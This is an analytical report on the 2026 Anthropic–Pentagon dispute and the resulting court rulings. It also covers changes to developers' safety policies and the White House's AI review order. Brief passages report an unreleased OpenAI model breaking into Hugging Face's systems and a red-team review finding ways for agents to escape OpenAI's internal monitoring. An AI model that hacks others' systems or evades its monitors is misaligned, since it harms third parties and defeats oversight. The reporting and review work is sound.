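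Both incidents seem weaker as evidence against Anthropic in the California court's account. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the government one, and Anthropic worked with officials to solve the problem. The executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and officials identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

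Excluding Anthropic from contractors' work has a separate justification. Defence contractors build Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government more broadly. He accepts that a company may criticise officials and turn down their business. But he argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

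The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In his memo, Michael had warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no such access, and the government did not rebut it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

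The reliability argument is a good reason to choose another supplier or ask for a different version of Claude, but a much weaker reason for contractors not to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### Why the courts reached different results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and federal law required different courts to hear the challenges. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under Section 3252. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

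Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress had written it for secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The other statute covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously alter it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation. He said Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", RedState reports, but thought the statute made them irrelevant.

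This reading could also apply to other frontier developers, since they too train their models to refuse some requests. The defence secretary would still have to find that the risk to national security was significant and that no milder measure would be enough. But courts will generally defer to the secretary on both points, so the requirements may not restrain a determined secretary much.

The courts also differed over free speech. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, and Lin found that the government had done so here. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the disagreement became public, and they announced the ban the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons for the designation.

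The appeals court's majority saw the case as a contract dispute. According to Steptoe, the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found that the company had not shown that the speech was the reason. In the majority's view, the Pentagon removed Anthropic because the company had refused a term that officials considered essential.

The two judgments are easier to reconcile if each applies only to the measures its court reviewed. The appeals court considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems and contracts, which a failed negotiation could explain. Lin also reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and an order that cut Anthropic off from private customers. Refusing a military contract term does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

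Lin and the appeals court majority also disagreed about procedure. The Pentagon's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Lin found no sign that officials had seriously considered milder measures, and held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. The majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic and let it contest the decision afterwards.

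### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented on the appeals court, thought Congress had meant the second statute, too, for threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk quotes her warning that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her description matches the choice Hegseth gave Anthropic on February 24, though not every official would use the power this way.

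On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, former national security advisers. They called the designation a "sham process", MeriTalk reports, because Hegseth had announced it four days before he issued the formal finding. They also argued that the government could lose access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of the designation.

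The group had served in administrations of both parties, but Haines, Sullivan and Rice had all held those posts under Democratic presidents. Nobody disputes the dates, so the group's point about timing does not depend on its politics, but its prediction that developers will give up safeguards is harder to assess.

The Trump administration opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, he noted that the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

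For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors. To apply the exclusion broadly, the Pentagon must post a formal order in the federal contracting database, which it had not yet done in mid-October, according to Steptoe.

### Did the companies race to the bottom?

Anthropic's position was weaker because the Pentagon could turn to its rivals. Hegseth told the company that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement showed within hours that he could act on the threat to use a rival instead. Another developer would conclude that refusing these terms would do it great harm without preventing the military from getting a frontier model.

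The military also has more freedom than before, even if OpenAI's limits are real. Until 2026, the frontier model on its classified networks came with two firm prohibitions. The military now has several suppliers, so if OpenAI's terms rule out a lawful use, officials can turn to a company whose terms allow it. In practice, the most permissive supplier with a good enough model for the task sets the limit.

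Other evidence fits a race to the bottom less well. OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its own ban in 2025. These changes were probably larger than any in the 2026 agreements, and both companies made them before the Pentagon had threatened anyone. The companies may have wanted military contracts or changed their minds about working with the armed forces.

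A race to the bottom also requires that the companies would have chosen a higher standard if they had acted together. OpenAI may have wanted a higher standard, since it says it shares Anthropic's two limits. There is no similar evidence for xAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms before Anthropic's deadline. If xAI never wanted those limits, it did not lower its standards by working without them.

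Anthropic did not lower its standards as its rivals had. On November 20, almost nine months after the ban, Michael still called it a supply chain risk because of its terms of service, according to Freedom Bunker. In most races to the bottom, the firm with the higher standard eventually lowers it to stay in business. Anthropic could hold out because most of its customers were outside the Pentagon.

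Anthropic also gained consumers while OpenAI faced a backlash. In March, protesters displayed models of killer robots outside the US Capitol to object to OpenAI's deal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. It was one of 15 that outside groups filed for Anthropic at the appeals court, compared with one for the government. Legal briefs are a poor measure of public opinion, but it is unusual for a company's staff to support a competitor in court. Employees who feel this strongly can make it harder for their company to drop a safeguard.

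It is unclear how much the refusal helped Anthropic's business. The company kept growing after the ban and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but it also released powerful new models in that period. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company may have lost those sales and still grown quickly for other reasons.

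What the dispute showed depends largely on whether the prohibitions in OpenAI's contract go beyond the law. If they don't, OpenAI gave up what Anthropic defended, and the case looks much more like a race to the bottom. If they do, the Pentagon accepted limits like Anthropic's from a company it liked better. That would support Lin's view that officials were punishing criticism, and other developers might learn to negotiate quietly instead of giving up their safeguards.

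### Little evidence about safety investment

The dispute concerned usage restrictions. Neither the contract papers nor the court rulings include evidence that a developer cut the staff, computing power or testing time it devoted to safety to please the Pentagon.

The 2025 contracts included a small amount of safety work. All four companies agreed to help the Pentagon forecast the risks of coming models, and Google was to lead seminars on responsible use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that companies had so far offered little evidence in their forecasts and tended to favour their own interests. She wanted independent assessments.

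The request for minimal refusals comes closest to affecting safety work, because developers train models to refuse partly to keep them from helping with dangerous tasks. A military version that rarely refused would be more dangerous if someone stole it or an insider misused it. But a developer could build one without changing its public model, and might have to do extra testing to confirm that the military model still behaved predictably.

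## Have developers weakened their safety policies, and was government the reason?

While Anthropic was refusing to drop two usage restrictions, it gave up a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic published a new version without the promise on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. OpenAI and Google had loosened their own commitments a year earlier. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Google dropped a ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance.

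Companies may have made these changes because of rivalry, because of government, or because they learned that their old promises did not work. If government contributed, officials may have pressed companies to loosen their policies, or they may have done nothing, leaving no common rule to protect a careful company from careless rivals. Only pressure from officials would support the claim that competition for government favour weakens safety.

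### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied safeguards to what a model could do. If a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, for example, it needed a set of protections called ASL-3. These included defences against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals.

If Anthropic could not put those protections in place at once, it could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. If the stopgaps failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete it if the problem was theft. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

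A footnote weakened these commitments. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

The footnote was broader than the original exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the policy's second version, in October 2024, three weeks before Trump's re-election. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 protections, it also narrowed those protections so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated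 insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that theft by an employee was a less likely route to that. Both changes came well before the Pentagon's ultimatum.

### What the new policy promises

The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep the ASL-3 protections. But for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, the old policy required security strong enough to stop government hackers, and the new one only recommends it for the industry. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

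Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. The table compares the 2025 version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. "Highly capable" models are those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | May 2025 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot put adequate safeguards in place | Pause training of comparable models; withdraw or delete the model if stopgaps fail | No general promise to pause, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
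| A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation | Anthropic keeps its basic protections but does not promise stronger ones |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | The usual rules apply | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
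| Every rival with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | The usual rules apply | Match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it can |

Anthropic's promise for when it has a lead closely resembles the 2013 race model, in which a leader that knows how far ahead it is can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic no longer promises any delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

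The change also shifts the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if it had evidence that a rival was careless. Now it is required to have the stronger safeguards only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In those cases, the new policy does not require the stronger safeguards that the old one would have kept.

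The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it is going ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The later revisions did not restore the promise to pause. They gave the trust the power to request an outside review, but required the complete report to go to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance.

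Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it after reading it more closely. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They had never thought the company likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards.

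They also describe a drawback of the change. A pause by a leading company would have been a costly and believable warning, and might have moved governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Companies had adopted such policies by imitating one another, and could weaken them the same way.

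### Was the Pentagon the reason?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it published the policy: tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, Washington had become hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

The problem with testing is real. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that a model is safe, but passing them does not prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

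This explains why Anthropic wanted different thresholds, but not why it dropped the pause. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, addressed that more directly, telling TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan presented this as a judgement about safety more than a wish to keep up, and said that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. The two are hard to separate in his argument, because stopping is useless only if rivals carry on.

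The timing made some observers suspect that Pentagon pressure was the reason. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that Anthropic dropped the pledge on the same day as the news of Hegseth's pressure. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the change was unrelated to its negotiations with the Pentagon. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying a link, but its denial is plausible. The new policy was a complete rewrite, published with a detailed list of safety goals and the company's first Risk Report, so work on it must have begun well before the ultimatum. The Pentagon's known demands concerned how the military could use Claude, not when Anthropic would pause training. Two days later, Amodei publicly refused those demands, which would be strange if the company had just rewritten its safety policy to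 please officials. Negotiations had been going on since autumn, so the wider dispute could have influenced the company's thinking, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

In *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, PauseAI suspects investors instead. The group, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. This evidence is as circumstantial as the date of the ultimatum. PauseAI's better point is that Anthropic held firm on two military uses but dropped the commitment that might have slowed the race. The company held firm despite a direct threat from its government, and by its own account it dropped the commitment because of what its rivals might do.

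Government inaction is more likely to have been part of the cause, since Anthropic cited it. If a federal law had required every developer to meet the same standard, the company would not have needed to make its strongest safeguards depend on what its rivals did. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

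Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, rejects this as an excuse. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that AI companies spent years obstructing broad regulation, and so created the race they now complain about. His criticism applies more to the industry as a whole than to Anthropic, which backed several state laws. But in March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts to win stronger rules fell short of what its own argument required. Amodei called for pacing six months later.

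### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision uses two capability thresholds instead. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical capability if it could create new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

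OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also describes the clause about rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set itself four conditions:

- It must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
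- It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote because it requires OpenAI to stay more careful than its rival, which the footnote did not require of Anthropic. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge using the clause, so outsiders should know if it ever does.

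Several developers could each meet the condition about overall risk and still raise that risk substantially between them. Suppose a reckless release creates a 2% chance of a disaster, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each could say that it had made little difference, but together they would have doubled the risk to 4%.

The clause is about rivals, and OpenAI did not mention officials when explaining it. The clause came three months before the Pentagon contracts and nine months before Hegseth told the department to demand "any lawful use". Rivalry is therefore the best explanation, though OpenAI named no competitor that had already behaved this way. The company seems to have been preparing for a danger it expected, as Anthropic was when it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

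The revision also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to OpenAI's rules on political campaigning and its work against influence operations. OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. A shift in OpenAI's view of what such a policy should do is a reasonable explanation for this change.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. This became urgent in August 2026, when the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Another unreleased OpenAI model had by then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework,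 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also said it was adding monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development, so this time it was tightening its practice as it rewrote the policy.

Some governments have also pushed developers to keep their safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic has written one too. Such laws make it harder for a developer to abandon its safety policy altogether, though it can still write a weaker one.

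### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

Google changed a usage restriction. Its 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The February 2025 version has no such list. Google instead promises to use appropriate human oversight and to act in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

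A ban on a category of work, such as building weapons, is easier to check than a requirement for "appropriate" oversight, because what counts as appropriate is a matter of judgement, and Google makes that judgement itself.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. They may well have believed this, since the wars and geopolitical tensions of the previous few years had changed many people's minds about military work.

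The explanation also suited a company that wanted military customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already open to military work. Google changed its principles two weeks after Trump took office and signed its Pentagon contract five months later. Of the three companies' changes, Google's is the one best explained by a wish for government favour, because its old ban directly blocked government work. Government pressure is a much weaker explanation, since no official is known to have threatened Google.

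### How much do developers spend on safety?

Published policies reveal little about safety investment, and the public evidence on testing time, staff and computing power is thin.

The main evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now had days instead of months, and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's answer is that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests that can keep up, alongside slower expert reviews.

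Automated tests may well do in an hour what once took a week. But Anthropic's experience with biology suggests a limit, because the quick tests stopped being informative once models could pass them. Assessing dangers of this kind depends on slow studies, and a company that releases a new model every few months has little time to run them.

Staff numbers are harder still to find. Developers announce new safety teams and departing researchers explain their reasons, but neither gives a count that outsiders could follow over several years. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would cost it little and be easy to check. The July 2026 policy makes one executive responsible for ensuring that safety work has sufficient resources, but does not specify how much is sufficient.

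In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team broke up in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, said as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This happened more than a year before the Pentagon contracts, so competition for them cannot have been the cause.

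OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a newer and different 20% figure, estimating that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. This covers running models, not the much larger calculations that train them. The share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to monitored work is not public, but if it were a tenth, monitoring would use about 2% of the total. Monitoring is still a substantial use of computing power for a company short of chips, and OpenAI took it on in a year when it was also expanding its military work.

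No public data show whether any developer invested less in safety after it began seeking government work. Published policies are a poor substitute because they make the most open companies look worst. Critics could compare Anthropic's old promise with its new one, but a developer that never promised to pause has no such promise to weaken.

### What outside reviewers found

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published two reviews of whether developers' efforts were adequate. METR first proposed the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, so it has a stake in such policies working.

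The first review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

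This is a serious criticism of a developer that many people regard as the most careful. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, that protection shrinks with each new generation. But the review also shows that the new policy has some value, because METR would have had much less to examine without a Risk Report. And the low level of assurance does not show that assurance has fallen, since nobody did a comparable review in earlier years.

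The other review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the system for three weeks with extensive access and found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. OpenAI's August announcement had listed such runs among the main things its earlier monitoring covered. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different systems.

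OpenAI has since closed much of this gap. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. In October it said it monitored every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The outside testing may have helped prompt these changes, but OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons. Neither METR review links the weaknesses it found to government contracts.

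### When developers chose to wait

OpenAI also slowed down in 2026, and its decisions are the best evidence that developers' safety standards have not simply fallen. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones. Many other research projects involving Astra had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI said the new standard had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

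In late September OpenAI postponed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reports that the delay was due to safety concerns and followed a review of the model's behaviour the week before. The report appeared the day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined other technology executives for lunch with Trump at the White House. So OpenAI held back a model while it was on good terms with the administration. If officials were demanding speed above all, either the demand was weak or OpenAI was willing to disappoint them.

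These delays also count against the strongest version of Kaplan's argument. He and others had suggested that it was pointless for one company to stop while its rivals continued. OpenAI did stop some of its work, and said this was because its safeguards were not ready. But a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended one Anthropic had once promised. OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to wait. A model that breaks into another company's computers during testing can lead to lawsuits and ruin its developer's reputation, and it might attack the developer's own systems next.

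Anthropic showed a different sort of restraint in spring 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The company gave up sales to the general public for a time, and the partners could use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

The government was one of those partners, so the release may have improved Anthropic's standing in Washington only weeks after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. In that case, a wish for government favour and a concern for safety were both reasons for the same decision.

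## How has access to the White House shaped the rules developers face?

During its first year, the second Trump administration treated AI safety mostly as an obstacle. In spring 2026, after officials saw how well Anthropic's Mythos could break into software, they began planning government reviews of powerful models before release. Developers and investors tried to influence those plans, and a few of them could phone the president. If this access left careful developers without a rule that applied to all developers, it could reduce safety even if no official asked a company to drop a safeguard.

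### What developers asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should set up an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Developers' written requests in 2025 were modest too. When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all responded, and none of them asked for a licensing agency. OpenAI proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. Google also wanted federal law to override state law. Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip exports, more electricity for data centres, and more government capacity to test models for dangers to national security.

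Some developers were already resisting regulation before Trump's return, once a specific bill threatened to impose costs on them. In August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, counts fifteen months between Altman's first testimony and that lobbying. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Eight Democratic members of Congress criticised it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. These events only partly fit the institute's argument that the companies' support for safeguards fell away as power shifted towards people who opposed them.

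Trump's return to office helps explain what AI developers asked for in 2025. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A developer that asked for licensing a month later would have confirmed Vance's suspicion and probably got nothing. The 2025 requests are therefore better evidence of what companies thought they could get than of what they believed.

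By June 2026 OpenAI was again asking for more regulation. It published a blueprint for federal rules that included evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate" (a condition for selling to the government). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements depend on steps the blueprint does not state. OpenAI had again moved in the same direction as the administration, which by then favoured some review of new models. But this may be because Mythos had given companies and officials the same new reason for concern.

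OpenAI was pressing for state regulation in May 2026. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cites people with knowledge of the matter who said the White House had approved the effort. If they are right, OpenAI had that approval before it lobbied the states, which suggests how much it valued good relations with Washington.

### State laws and campaign money

Trump had tried to discourage state AI laws in his December 2025 order. He created a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

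Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reports that the Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. If xAI wins, every developer subject to the law will benefit, not just xAI. Officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills, according to Axios reporting cited by Platformer. Still, Illinois now requires safety audits of AI developers, and California has passed laws on how to approve AI auditors.

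Developers and their investors also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

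The first fund's 2025 total was about six times Anthropic's gift. Both sums date from early in the campaign and are a poor guide to what each side had spent by November, but they show that developers disagree about regulation strongly enough to finance opposing candidates.

### Ninety days or fourteen?

Early in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test. Officials then drafted an executive order that would have extended these arrangements.

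*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft under which a developer could ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would set the threshold using secret tests. If the model qualified, the developer could give agencies access up to 90 days before public release, so that the agencies could find and fix vulnerable software. The drafters wrote that nothing in this section of the draft authorised mandatory licensing.

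Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that some companies wanted to cut the review window from 90 days to 14. They had reasons besides a dislike of oversight. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI had the resources to review as many models as developers were releasing, and cite a policy expert's observation that six had recently come out in three months. Because the review was voluntary, a long window would also have penalised the developers most willing to cooperate, since they would have released their models later than those that did not take part. A shorter window would have reduced that penalty but given agencies less time to find problems.

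OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the AI safety order, according to Politico reporting cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

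### Who changed the president's mind?

News organisations agree most closely about David Sacks's role. He had recently left his job as White House AI adviser but still sat on a presidential council on science and technology. Officials had briefed him on the draft, and he had said he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter window. On the morning of the planned signing, he called Trump without telling White House staff and, in one official's words, "derailed it".

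The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also helped persuade Trump not to sign the order. Musk and Meta dispute this. Musk wrote that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after deciding not to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also came after the decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, so the disagreement is about which conversations came before the decision.

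Both accounts may be self-serving. Musk and Zuckerberg would not want the public to think they had blocked a safety measure, and the unnamed officials had lost an argument and might have preferred to blame outsiders. xAI had agreed to government testing only two weeks earlier, which fits Musk's denial, although he could have accepted an informal arrangement and still disliked a presidential order.

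Mint, drawing on the Post's account, sets out the arguments that Trump's callers made and the replies from officials:

- Companies would feel compelled to take part, whatever the order's wording, because they would fear the consequences of releasing a model without clearance. Officials pointed to the clause that ruled out licensing.
- Reviews could delay small updates to existing models. Officials replied that the order covered only frontier models.
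- A future president could use the system more harshly. Officials answered that a future president would not be bound by this order anyway.

The last reply is only partly convincing. A later president could write a new order, but would find it easier to impose mandatory reviews if agencies already had the tests and staff to carry them out. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a similar point about the version Trump eventually signed, describing it as voluntary in form but a significant addition to the government's machinery.

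Trump was also receptive to the callers. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. They got less of what they wanted than the companies did, although polls suggested that much of the public shared their worries.

### What survived in June

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The order cut the review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The companies that wanted 14 days got about four-fifths of the cut they had asked for. The review remained voluntary, the NSA kept its role in deciding which models qualified, and the clause against licensing stayed.

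The change from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it seems, because the two periods end at different points. Press accounts describe the 90 days as time before public release. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners test it for another month, the government will have had the model for two months before the public can use it. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could give the government only two days.

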